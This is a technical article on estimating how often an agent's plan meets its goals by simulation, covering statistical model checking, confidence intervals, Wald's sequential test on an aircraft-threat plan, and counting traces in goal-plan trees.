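# Estimating by simulation how often an agent's plan achieves its goals

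## What is being estimated, and why exact answers are often out of reach

Simulation is a common way to estimate how reliable a plan is. Someone writes a computer model of the world, runs the plan in it many times, and takes the share of runs that met the goal as an estimate of how often the plan would work. When the goal is a formally stated property and statistics puts limits on the error, the method is called statistical model checking. Engineers use it on systems with random behaviour that are too complicated to analyse on paper. *A survey of statistical model checking* (Agha and Palmskog, 2018) gives a typical requirement for a communication system, that the probability of a queue holding more than five messages within some time limit must be less than 0.01.

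### Agents, plans, goals and traces

An agent is anything that chooses and carries out actions, such as a robot, a trading program or a person. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes a simple one, a delivery robot that moves between a coffee shop, an office, a mail room and a laboratory. The robot has six actions: move clockwise, move counterclockwise, pick up coffee, deliver coffee, pick up mail and deliver mail. Five facts describe its situation: its location, whether it has coffee, whether it has mail, whether mail is waiting, and whether Sam, who works in the office, wants coffee. A state is one full set of values for those facts.

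A plan specifies how an agent chooses its actions. The simplest kind is a fixed list of actions, such as picking up coffee, moving clockwise to the office, and delivering the coffee. Other plans branch on what happens (if the cup is empty, go back) or repeat a step until it works. A goal is a condition that an execution of the plan either satisfies or doesn't. It can concern the end of the execution (Sam no longer wants coffee), some moment along the way, or every moment, as with a safety rule against entering the laboratory. The textbook also lists resource goals, such as using as little fuel as possible. We can estimate a success rate for these only after someone sets a limit, so that each execution either succeeds or fails.

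Each execution of a plan produces a trace, the sequence of actions and states it went through. A run is one simulated execution. In the textbook's version of the robot, every action has a single certain effect, so the three-step coffee plan has exactly one trace from a given starting state, and checking that trace shows whether the plan achieves its goals. Estimation becomes useful when the same plan can unfold in different ways, because the coffee machine jams or somebody bumps into the robot. The environment model is the set of assumptions that determine how the simulated world responds to the agent, including what can go wrong and usually how often. According to *Agent Design Space*, from the same textbook, the best an agent can have in many cases is a probability distribution over the effects of an action.

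### Two different success rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot picks up the coffee 90 percent of the time, and that when it has coffee it reaches the office without spilling it 90 percent of the time. The plan then has three possible traces, and only the first satisfies the goal: the robot gets the coffee and delivers it, gets the coffee and spills it, or never gets the coffee.

The satisfaction proportion is the share of all possible traces that satisfy the goal, with each trace counted once. Here it is 1/3. The satisfaction probability is the chance that an execution satisfies the goal, so it weights each trace by its probability. Here it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two agree for every possible goal only when all traces are equally likely, though they may happen to match for a particular goal in other cases.

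Somebody waiting for coffee cares about the probability. The proportion can be calculated without knowing any probabilities, but it depends on how finely the model divides up the world. If a modeller records whether the coffee spilled in the corridor or in the doorway, one failing trace becomes two and the proportion drops from 1/3 to 1/4, while the probability stays at 0.81. An ordinary simulation produces each trace as often as the environment model makes it likely, so the share of successful runs estimates the probability. Estimating the proportion requires sampling that gives every trace the same chance. The issue comes up with goal-plan trees, which list an agent's possible plans and their subgoals.

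A single measure can mix the two kinds of weighting. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sand castle, where digging a moat first improves the odds that the castle survives the waves. One plan in the paper contains three digging steps and two building steps and leaves their order partly open. The plan succeeds with probability 0.65625 if all the digging comes first, and 0.671875 if the third dig comes between the two attempts to build. The paper's "average" value for the plan gives equal weight to every permitted ordering of the individual steps. Four orderings produce the worse sequence and two produce the better one, so the average is about 0.6615. Counting each distinct sequence once would give about 0.6641. The difference is small in this example, but it comes entirely from the choice of what to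 count as one item, and neither average reflects how an actual agent would choose its order.

### Why exact verification breaks down

Exact verification means computing the proportion or probability from a model of the system, without sampling error. For a short plan and a small world this is easy. The calculation runs backwards. After the last step, the chance of success is 1 in a goal state and 0 in any other. One step earlier, the chance in each state is the average of the chances in the states that could come next, weighted by how likely each one is:

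p(s, k + 1) = Σ t(s, s′) × p(s′, k)

Here p(s, k) is the chance of success from state s with k steps left, t(s, s′) is the probability that the next action leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state s′. Repeating this until no steps remain gives the answer for the starting state. The sand-castle plan "dig, dig, build" can be worked out this way without simulation. Each dig produces a moat with probability 1/2 if there isn't one already, so after two digs a moat exists with probability 3/4. Building works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The plan therefore succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

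Exact answers are often out of reach because each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. The delivery robot has four locations and four yes-or-no facts, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. Adding a fifth fact, such as whether the battery is low, makes 128. Thirty yes-or-no facts alone give 1,073,741,824 states, as *Agent Design Space* points out, and a full table of the probabilities of moving from each of those states to each other one would have about 10¹⁸ entries for every action. Real tools store only the moves that can happen and compress what they store, but this just postpones the problem.

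In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Once a computer has listed the chain's states, it can find the probability of reaching a goal by solving a system of linear equations, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states. But the number of states is still a problem in 2026. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, call the size of the state space a long-standing bottleneck, and cite evidence that the performance of current tools drops sharply when the model no longer fits in memory. Their method replaces certain sequences of moves with single moves when the difference cannot affect the property being checked. It made Storm, a leading tool for exact checking, up to 18 times faster on benchmark problems. Each yes-or-no fact added to the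 description of a state can double the number of states, so if running time grows in proportion to that number, an 18-fold speedup makes room for only about four more facts.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk gave strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could work from the rules of the world without listing the states, at least in the worst cases. They studied the problem of deciding whether a given plan's probability of success in a given planning domain is greater than a given threshold. The difficulty depends on how the description of the domain is written.

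If the description lists every state, the problem is complete for the class PL (probabilistic logarithmic space), which means that it belongs to PL and is as hard as any problem in it. PL contains the problems that a computer can decide by a majority vote over the random branches of a computation whose memory use grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in PL can be solved in polynomial time, and very fast parallel methods exist too, so evaluating a plan is easy relative to the length of the list of states. This holds for plans with or without loops.

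A compact description instead gives rules for how each action changes each fact, and it can be exponentially shorter than the list. For plans without loops, the problem is then complete for PP, probabilistic polynomial time. The answer to a PP problem is yes when more than half of the random branches of a polynomial-time computation end in "accept". The classic example asks whether most assignments of true and false to a logical formula's variables make the formula true. Littman and colleagues turned that question into a one-step plan that sets every variable at random and checks the formula. The plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when most assignments satisfy the formula. A fast, exact method for evaluating plans would therefore give a fast method for this counting problem and for everything else in PP. That includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick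 to check. Few researchers believe that all PP problems have fast solutions, though it remains possible in principle. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and many real models have structure that an exact tool can exploit.

Plans with loops are even harder to evaluate. Evaluating them from a compact description is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This holds even when every action has only one possible effect, because a short loop can pass through an exponential number of states before it stops.

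Simulation gets around the first of these obstacles because a compact description is enough to generate the next state. The computer goes through the facts one at a time and flips a suitably weighted coin for each, so a run of a plan without loops takes little computation even when the list of states would never fit in memory. Simulation estimates the probability to within a stated margin, but it cannot answer the exact question in the theorem. With thirty variables, a formula that exactly half of the assignments satisfy and a formula that one more assignment satisfies differ in probability by less than one part in a billion, and no practical number of runs would tell them apart. Simulation also doesn't help with extremely long loops, which is one reason why people who use statistical model checking usually limit the length of a run.

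### From runs to an estimate

The basic estimator is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs, n. If the runs are independent and the true satisfaction probability is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and p. In practice p is unknown, so we substitute the estimate into this formula. One more decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many runs. For the coffee plan, with p = 0.81, the standard error is about 0.039 after 100 runs and 0.0039 after 10,000.

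A confidence interval turns this into a range, using a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95 percent. Introductory courses teach the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this formula can be badly wrong near 0 and 1. If ten runs all succeed, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 100 percent, which ten runs cannot justify. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, classify the formula as unsound because for many values of p it covers the true value less often than it should. They also surveyed the default settings of existing tools and found that, of the ten that let a user fix the margin of error in advance, only two used a method with a proven guarantee.

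Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in n independent trials. For a 95 percent interval, the lower end is the success probability p at which at least as many successes as observed would occur with probability 2.5 percent. The upper end is the value of p at which at most as many successes as observed would occur with probability 2.5 percent. For 81 successes in 100 runs, the interval is about 0.72 to 0.88. The interval contains the true p at least 95 percent of the time, whatever p is, but it is sometimes wider than necessary.

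Someone planning a simulation needs to know the number of runs beforehand. Hoeffding's inequality, which Budde and colleagues call the Okamoto bound in this setting, supplies a simple answer:

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

Here e is the error allowed and d is the chance of exceeding it. For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 runs. Lowering d to 0.01 raises the number only to 26,492, but halving e quadruples it.

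The main attraction of this approach is that the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the state space, which isn't in the formula. The same 18,445 runs are enough for the robot with 64 states and for a system with more states than anyone could list. A larger system may well make each run slower, but the simulator only has to hold the current state in memory.

Hoeffding's formula also requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues calculated that the Clopper-Pearson interval reaches the same margin with 9,701 runs in its worst case, when about half of the runs succeed, and they advise against using the Hoeffding bound to estimate probabilities. Checking the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks narrow enough breaks the guarantee. Stopping early requires a test designed for it, such as the one used in the 2002 evaluation of an aircraft's plan.

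### When no run fails

A margin of error of 0.01 is too wide if the acceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Simulations of a very reliable plan usually show no failures, so it matters how much the absence of failures proves about the plan's reliability.

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more at 95 percent confidence requires that chance to be at most 5 percent when f = 0.001, which takes 2,995 clean runs. Conversely, n clean runs give an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − d^(1/n), where d is the accepted chance of error. This is a one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns the reliability of policies learned by trial and error, gives a less demanding example in which about 45 clean episodes rule out a failure rate of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence.

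When an event has not occurred in n trials, a quick approximation for the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its probability is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with no complications in 100 patients can rule out only a risk above about 3 percent.

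*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to standard sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers from language models. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 73.1 percent chance of a perfect score on the 313 prompts of one such set, StrongREJECT. The largest set in the comparison has 2,100 prompts, still too few to rule out that rate at 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on it would put the rate below about 1 in 700, assuming that the prompts behave like independent draws. If the prompts were variations on one another, a perfect score would be weaker evidence of a low rate.

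A single failure raises the number of runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to roughly 4,700. Ruling out a rate of one in a million by plain simulation would take about three million runs with no failures. Special sampling methods exist for failures this rare.

### Errors that more runs leave in place

All of these guarantees are about the satisfaction probability in the environment model, which may differ from the probability in the real world. The distance between an estimate and the real success rate is at most the sum of sampling error and model error. Sampling error is the distance between the estimate and the model's true probability. Model error is the distance between the model's probability and the real one. More runs reduce sampling error but not model error.

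Suppose the coffee robot's simulator assumes a 10 percent chance of a spill, but the chance in the actual building is 30 percent. The real success rate is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A simulation with 18,445 runs will very probably give an estimate within 0.01 of 0.81, and a million runs will give an estimate even closer to 0.81. Both estimates are about 0.18 too high. Similarly, 2,995 clean runs in a simulator with no people in the corridor provide no information about the risk of hitting somebody.

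The probabilities in a model are often rough estimates themselves. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, distinguish the randomness of a process, like the toss of a coin, from ignorance about it, like not knowing whether the coin is biased. Exact verification traditionally assumes that there is no such ignorance, and they say this assumption is often unrealistic. In their example, a die of unknown bias is thrown five times and produces no ones. Hoeffding's inequality at 90 percent confidence then puts the chance of a one anywhere between 0 and 0.55. A modeller who has watched the robot carry only five cups of coffee knows about as little about how often it spills.

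Measuring model error requires observations of the real system. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method that uses such observations to evaluate robot arms that pick up and move objects. They ran a few trials both on a real robot and in a matching simulation, and many more in simulation only. Their estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference between the real and simulated scores (real minus simulated) in the paired trials. In one experiment with 60 paired trials, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16.

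That is a modest improvement for 700 simulations, and adding more soon stopped helping. In an experiment with a second control policy, Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 extra simulations, but their main method gained almost nothing after the first 5,000. The correction limited the gain because it relied on the same 60 paired trials however many simulations they ran. When they restricted the second policy to three starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about zero. None of the methods that used simulation then gave a narrower interval than the 60 real trials alone.

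## An aircraft plan accepted after 201 simulated runs

CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, is a system for controlling machines such as unmanned aircraft. Its original planner looked only for plans that it could prove safe. In many settings no such plan exists, or finding one takes too much computation. In *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Musliner (2002) therefore extended CIRCA to accept plans that might fail, using simulation to decide whether a plan fails rarely enough.

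The example is a plan for an aircraft that may come under radar threat. The goal is to avoid being hit for 200 time units, and the plan is acceptable if its failure probability (one minus the satisfaction probability) is at most 0.05.

### The model of the aircraft and the threat

The aircraft is on its normal path or an evasive path, and it is under threat or not. Those four combinations and a failure state are the only states in the model. The difficulty is in the timing. Every event has a random delay with its own probability distribution:

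| Event | State in which it can occur | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A radar threat appears | Normal path, no threat | Exponential, averaging 150 |
| The aircraft begins evading | Normal path, threat | Uniform between 25 and 50 |
| The enemy hits the aircraft | Either path, threat | 120 plus an exponential delay averaging 50 |
| The threat ends | Evasive path, threat | Uniform between 50 and 100 |
| The aircraft returns to its normal path | Evasive path, no threat | Uniform between 25 and 50 |

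The plan consists of two actions, beginning and ending the evasion. The environment model supplies the other three events. When several events are possible in the same state, the one with the shortest remaining delay happens first.

CIRCA's original verifier would have rejected this plan because it used only the shortest and longest possible delays. The aircraft always begins evading within 50 time units of the threat's appearance, but the threat can last another 100 after that, for a total of 150, and a hit is possible after 120. This combination is uncommon, but the verifier ignored probabilities and so could not take that into account.

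The probabilistic checkers of the time couldn't handle the plan either. Those that could test a numerical limit on a probability required a continuous-time Markov chain, in which every delay is exponential. An exponential delay has no memory, so the chance that a threat appears in the next minute is the same however long the aircraft has been flying. The remaining delay before evasion, however, depends on how much time has passed. If the aircraft has not begun evading 40 time units after the threat appeared, it must do so within the next ten. The time to a hit also keeps running when the aircraft changes path. Predicting what is likely to happen next therefore requires the reading of every running clock as well as the current state, and those readings can take infinitely many values. Such a model is called a generalized semi-Markov process. Younes and Musliner point out that another existing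 method accepted this kind of model but could not express a numerical limit on a probability.

### Two simulated runs

Simulating the model is easier. The program draws a random delay for each event possible in the current state and moves time forward to the earliest one. In the new state, it draws delays for events that have just become possible, while events that were already possible keep the time they had left. The run ends when the aircraft reaches the failure state or the next event would fall after time 200.

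Slides that Musliner and Younes prepared under the same title show two runs. In one, a threat appears at time 44.1, and the program draws a delay of 48.7 for the start of the evasion and 140.9 for the hit. The aircraft begins evading at 92.8, with 92.2 left before the hit. The program also draws a delay for the end of the threat, which is longer than 92.2. The enemy therefore hits the aircraft at 185.0, and the run counts as a failure. With a time limit of 180, it would have counted as a success.

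In the other run, the threat appears at 41.9, the evasion begins at 87.7 and the threat ends at 181.2. The aircraft would return to its normal path at 224.6, which is after the limit, so the run ends as a success. The aircraft is under threat for 139.3 time units, almost as long as in the failed run, and survives because the random delay before a hit is longer.

### Wald's test

Estimating the failure probability to within 0.01 with Hoeffding's formula would take 18,445 runs. CIRCA only had to determine whether the probability was above or below 0.05, which usually takes far fewer. Younes and Musliner borrowed a method from factory quality control, where inspectors decide whether to accept a batch of goods by testing some of the items. The statistician Abraham Wald published the version they used, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. The test is sequential because the results so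 far determine whether to continue.

No test can reliably separate a failure probability of 0.0499 from one of 0.0501 with a reasonable number of runs. The user therefore chooses an indifference region around the threshold, in which either verdict is acceptable. Younes and Musliner extended it by 0.01 on each side. The test then compares two hypotheses:

- The plan is good: its failure probability is at most 0.04.
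- The plan is bad: its failure probability is at least 0.06.

The user also chooses α, the tolerated chance of rejecting a good plan, and β, the tolerated chance of accepting a bad one. Both error rates were 0.05 in the example.

After n runs with f failures, the test computes how much more likely those results would be if the failure probability were 0.06 than if it were 0.04:

R = (0.06/0.04)^f × (0.94/0.96)^(n − f)

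Each failure multiplies R by 1.5, and each success multiplies it by about 0.979. The test rejects the plan when R reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19 here. It accepts the plan when R falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19. Otherwise the test continues with another run.

These limits control the errors because every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as likely at a failure probability of 0.06 as at 0.04. Otherwise the test would not have stopped there. The total chance of rejection at 0.04 is therefore at most 1/19 of the chance at 0.06. Since the chance at 0.06 cannot exceed 1, the test rejects a plan with a failure probability of 0.04 at most 1/19 of the time, or about 5.3 percent, and rejects safer plans even less often. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of accepting a bad plan to 5.3 percent. This is slightly more than the 5 percent requested, but Wald also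 proved that the two error rates cannot add up to more than 10 percent.

Taking logarithms turns the two limits into parallel straight lines on a graph of failures against runs:

Accept when f ≤ 0.0494n − 6.90

Reject when f ≥ 0.0494n + 6.90

With no failures, the test accepts the plan at run 140. Each failure delays acceptance by about 20 runs, to run 161 after one failure and run 181 after two. In the published example, the test accepted the plan at run 201, after three failures. Rejection at that point would have required 17 failures. The test can reject the plan after eight runs at the earliest, if all eight fail.

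The number of runs depends on chance and on how far the plan's failure probability is from the threshold. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 660 runs for a plan with a failure probability of 0.04 and 580 for one with 0.06. No other test with the same error rates has a lower average at those two probabilities, and one with a fixed number of runs would need about 1,270. The average is highest, at about 1,016 runs, for a plan almost exactly on the threshold. Doubling the half-width of the indifference region to 0.02 reduces this highest average to about 240.

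A test has no maximum length, although it ends eventually with probability 1. Younes and Musliner suggest that a user who needs a limit set it at three times the worst-case average, about 3,050 runs here. If the test reaches that limit, the user decides by which line is nearer. They say this has a negligible effect on the error rates.

### Was the verdict right, and what did it guarantee?

The example can be checked with ordinary calculus. Only the first threat matters. A second one could appear no earlier than time 100, since beginning the evasion, waiting out the threat and returning to the normal path take at least 25 + 50 + 25 time units. A hit would then take at least 120 more, which is past the time limit. The plan therefore fails exactly when the hit delay is shorter than the time to begin evading plus the remaining duration of the threat, and the first threat appears early enough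 for the hit to fall within the limit. Integrating over the distributions in the table gives a failure probability of about 0.024. Accepting the plan was correct, and the test would accept a plan this safe more than 99.9 percent of the time. It would take about 270 runs on average, compared with 201 in the published test.

Three of the 201 runs failed, a share of about 0.015, which is lower than the true value. Much of the difference is due to chance, but the stopping rule contributes too, because the test accepts a plan sooner when few of the early runs fail. The share of failures when a sequential test stops therefore shouldn't be treated as an ordinary estimate of the failure probability.

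Younes and Musliner write that "we are 95% confident" that the failure probability is below 0.06. This is nearly right as a statement about the procedure. If a plan's failure probability is 0.06 or more, the test will accept it, and so wrongly indicate "below 0.06", at most 5.3 percent of the time, which is the kind of guarantee a confidence interval provides.

The probability that an accepted plan is good depends partly on how often the planner produces good plans, so a test with 5 percent error rates doesn't guarantee that 95 percent of accepted plans have a failure probability below 0.06. Suppose a planner produces 90 plans with a failure probability of 0.06 for every 10 with 0.04. If the test makes each error 5 percent of the time, it accepts on average 4.5 of the bad plans and 9.5 of the good ones, so about a third of the accepted plans are bad.

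When CIRCA's verifier rejects a plan, the planner revises it and submits another, and the 5 percent limit on wrongly accepting a plan applies to each submission separately. A planner that submits 14 different plans, each with a failure probability of 0.06, has about an even chance of getting at least one accepted. Plans with a much higher failure probability are accepted far less often, so the planner is unlikely to end up with a terrible plan this way. A designer who wants a limit for the whole search has to make β smaller.

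The guarantee also assumes that the delays in the table are right. If the enemy could hit the aircraft 100 time units after the threat appears instead of 120, the same calculation would give a failure probability of about 0.10, twice the threshold. But a test using a simulator still set to 120 would be just as likely to accept the plan. Younes and Musliner don't report where their distributions came from, which hardly matters for a demonstration of the method but would matter more than the choice of test for a real aircraft.

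### From one planner to a general method

Younes began this work in the summer of 2001 as an intern at Honeywell Laboratories, where Musliner asked him to write a simulation-based verifier for CIRCA. In his doctoral thesis, *Verification and Planning for Stochastic Processes with Asynchronous Events* (2005), Younes credits Musliner with originating its topic and says that the verifier "later grew into" statistical model checking. He developed the general method with his supervisor, Reid Simmons. Budde and colleagues regard two papers as the field's original works, one by Younes and Simmons and the other by Hérault and others.

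The CIRCA verifier checked only whether the aircraft would reach a failure state before a deadline. The general method can check any system that a computer can simulate against a property written in a formal logic, such as "the probability that the queue fills up within 50 seconds is below 0.5". Each run either satisfies the property inside the probability statement or doesn't, and Wald's test uses these results to decide whether the statement is true.

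Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006), in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, compared this with exact checking, using the numerical methods of PRISM, a widely used model checker. They needed systems that PRISM could handle, so they used continuous-time Markov chains. One was a pair of queues in series, and another was a server that visits stations in turn. Adding a station roughly doubles the number of states.

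Memory limited the exact method, but the statistical method never ran out of it. PRISM had to store three numbers, or 24 bytes, for every state, even when it compressed the rest of the model. With 700 megabytes, it could handle at most 31 million states in theory, and the largest models in practice had about 27 million. Computers now have much more memory, but 64 gigabytes would raise the theoretical limit only to about 2.7 billion states, enough for six or seven more yes-or-no facts.

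The running time of both methods is roughly proportional to the number of events that can happen before the deadline. For the exact method, it is also proportional to the number of possible moves between states, which is at least as large as the number of states in these models. For the statistical method, it is also proportional to the number of runs. Like Hoeffding's formula, Wald's doesn't contain the number of states.

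A larger model can still take longer to test. In the pair of queues, messages arrive faster when the queues have more capacity, so each run contains more events. Changing the size of a model can also move the true probability closer to the threshold, which sharply increases the number of runs. Younes and colleagues found peaks in their graphs wherever this happened, and low, nearly flat stretches elsewhere.

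The exact method was faster on small models and better when the user wanted high accuracy, since extra digits took almost no additional computation. Reducing the statistical test's error rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only about doubled the number of runs, but narrowing the indifference region increased it much more. When Younes tested whether a system met a requirement of 99.999 percent reliability, with a region only 0.00001 wide, one test took more than 35 million runs. He and Musliner had already suggested importance sampling as a possible remedy in 2002, but left it to future work.

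Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2004) argued in an earlier version of the comparison that simulation, usually considered a last resort, should be a "first resort" while engineers are still designing a system. A rough answer within seconds is often enough to discard a bad design.

### Why a narrow interval is a bad reason to stop

Wald's test gives only a yes-or-no answer. People who want to estimate the probability itself often recompute a confidence interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. With this stopping rule, the interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the true probability as often as its confidence level states.

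If a plan succeeds 95 percent of the time and checking starts after the tenth run, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten runs succeeded. The textbook interval then has zero width and contains only 100 percent, so the rule stops the simulation with an interval that misses the true rate. This makes the interval wrong in at least 60 percent of cases, when it should be wrong in 5 percent.

Requiring more runs before the first check or using a better interval makes this less extreme, but neither removes the cause, which is that the width of an interval depends on the results. With a Clopper-Pearson interval at 90 percent confidence and a margin of 0.05 on either side, a simulation can stop after 29 successes in a row, but it needs about 290 runs if half of them succeed. A lucky streak therefore makes the estimate too high and ends the simulation before later runs can correct it. Budde and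 colleagues calculated how often the interval contains the true value under this stopping rule. For some success probabilities it does so less than 90 percent of the time, even though the same interval is reliable when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

Their survey of default settings found these rules in tools that estimate a probability to within a chosen margin:

| Default rule | Tools | Assessment by Budde and colleagues |
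|---|---|---|
| Stop when the textbook interval is narrow enough (the Chow-Robbins rule) | COSMOS, MultiVeStA | Unsound |
| The same with an interval based on Student's t distribution | FIG, HYPEG, PRISM | Unsound |
| The same with a Clopper-Pearson interval | UPPAAL SMC | Unsound |
| Chen's sequential method | SMC Storm, earlier versions of MODES | No errors found in tests, but no complete proof |
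| Number of runs from Hoeffding's inequality, fixed in advance | Plasma Lab, SBIP | Sound, but needs too many runs |

Statisticians widely use the Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, but like the textbook interval, these are unsound even with a fixed number of runs. Most of them reach the stated confidence on average over all possible success probabilities but fall below it for some individual probabilities. That may be acceptable in a survey, but someone verifying a safety-critical system needs the guarantee to hold for that particular system.

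The harm this does in practice varies. Budde and colleagues tested the Chow-Robbins rule at 95 percent confidence on 44 benchmark problems that ask for an average, such as the expected number of messages before a protocol finishes, and repeated each analysis 5,000 times. Over all the problems, the intervals contained the true value 93.7 percent of the time, close to the target. On the worst problem they contained it 72.3 percent of the time, and on 16 of the 44 the shortfall was too large to be chance. A user with a new model cannot easily tell whether the intervals will fall short on it.

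The simplest sound alternative is to calculate how many runs the worst case requires and do exactly that many, as MODES now does with the Clopper-Pearson interval. Another is to allocate part of the allowed error to a small first batch, which gives a rough estimate of the probability, and use that estimate to calculate how many more runs are needed. Wald's test is also sound if the user accepts that either verdict is possible when the probability is inside the indifference region.

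### When one run takes seven minutes

Stopping early is most tempting when each run takes a great deal of computing, as it does when the simulation contains language models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much computing this takes, using the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In that model, agents of two types live on a grid. An agent is happy if enough of its neighbours are of its own type, and moves to an empty cell if not.

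In the modified version, one agent used a language model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, to classify its neighbours. Each neighbour had a short description, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and the language model had to decide which neighbours were similar to an agent that liked blue or red. All the other agents followed the usual rule. The study estimated the average share of happy agents at each of 60 steps rather than the success rate of a plan, but the statistical problem is the same.

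The analysis used 20 runs of each version. The runs took about 2 seconds in total for the original model and 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, for the version with the language model. Each of those slower runs called the language model 61 times, at about 7.3 seconds per call. At that speed, 201 runs, as in the aircraft example, would take about 25 hours.

Blando and colleagues used MultiVeStA, set to produce a 95 percent confidence interval at most 0.1 wide. By default, it stops when the interval looks narrow enough, the rule that Budde and colleagues call unsound. Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee the same precision for any one step, but it requires 738 runs, which would take a little over a minute with the original model and 3.8 days with the language model.

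The 20 runs may well have given accurate averages. The share of happy agents rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1 in both versions, and Blando and colleagues attribute the small number of runs to low variation in the model. But the evidence for low variation comes from the same 20 runs. An unusual event that happens in one run out of ten would have a 12 percent chance of being absent from all 20. This is a realistic worry with language models. In preliminary checks, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 got stuck when it had to classify several neighbours at once. The 4-billion version passed, but it faced that task only six times.

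The study found no statistically significant difference between the two versions, but with this design that is weak evidence that language models leave such simulations unchanged. The grid has 400 cells and is about 80 percent full, so it holds roughly 320 agents. If the language model misjudges its agent's happiness, the share of happy agents changes directly by only about 0.003, compared with an interval width of 0.1. The study could have detected only a mistake that spread to many other agents.

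Using several computers at once allows more runs, but it can introduce an error into a sequential test. In the aircraft example, a failed run ends when the hit occurs, while a successful run usually continues to the time limit. If the test counted results in the order they arrived, failures would tend to come first, and the test could reject a good plan before the slower successes finished. Younes avoided this by fixing in advance the order in which the test would count results from each machine. In his experiment, adding a second, slower computer reduced the total time to about 70 percent of what the first had needed alone.

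## Sampling the possible executions of a goal-plan tree

The plan for CIRCA's aircraft contained a single response to a threat, so its runs differed only because of the random delays. Other programs contain several plans for the same goal, and the agent picks one while it is running. Such a program can run in many different ways even in a completely predictable world.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals it has begun to pursue, each with a partly completed plan. Programmers write the plans beforehand and state when each one applies. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent that has to get home. It can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, or take the bus. If it walks to the station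 and finds that the trains are late, it drops that plan and tries another.

### Goals, plans and coherent traces

A goal-plan tree lists the plans that can achieve a goal, the subgoals in those plans, and the plans for those subgoals. The agent needs only one plan for each goal, but to complete a plan it must carry out every action and achieve every subgoal in it. The coffee robot might have this tree:

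- Goal: Sam has coffee
  - Fetch plan
    - Action: pick up coffee
    - Subgoal: reach the office
      - Clockwise plan: move clockwise once
      - Counterclockwise plan: move counterclockwise three times
      - Lift plan: take the service lift (only with an empty tray)
    - Action: deliver coffee
  - Courier plan
    - Action: order a delivery from the coffee shop (only if a courier is free)

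The tree's structure allows four traces, one for the courier and one for each route to the office. The lift route can't happen, because the robot has just put coffee on its tray. A programmer might still include it, since the robot also has to reach the office for other reasons.

In *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information*, Yao, Alechina and colleagues (2021) call a trace coherent if, whenever one step makes a condition false and a later step requires it, some step in between makes it true again. The coffee tree has three coherent traces.

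### How fast the number of traces grows

To count the traces of a goal, we add up the traces of its plans. To count the traces of a plan, we multiply the traces of its subgoals. Suppose every goal has two plans, and every plan has two subgoals except those at the bottom of the tree, which have none. If N(d) is the number of traces of a tree with d layers of goals, then N(1) = 2 and

N(d) = 2 × N(d − 1)² = 2^(2^d − 1)

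Four layers give 32,768 traces and six layers give about 9 × 10¹⁸. These counts include incoherent traces.

They also assume that every action works. Winikoff and Cranefield counted what happens when any action can fail and the agent responds to a failed plan by trying another plan for the same goal. With one layer of goals and two plans of one action each, there are four ways to succeed: either plan works at once, or either plan fails and the other one works. There are two ways to fail, since the agent can try the two plans in either order. Their formulas give these figures for larger trees, with one action before, between and after the subgoals of each plan:

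| Layers of goals | Traces if no action fails | Successful traces with retries | Failed traces with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 32,768 | 1.2 × 10⁵² | 4.8 × 10⁵² |

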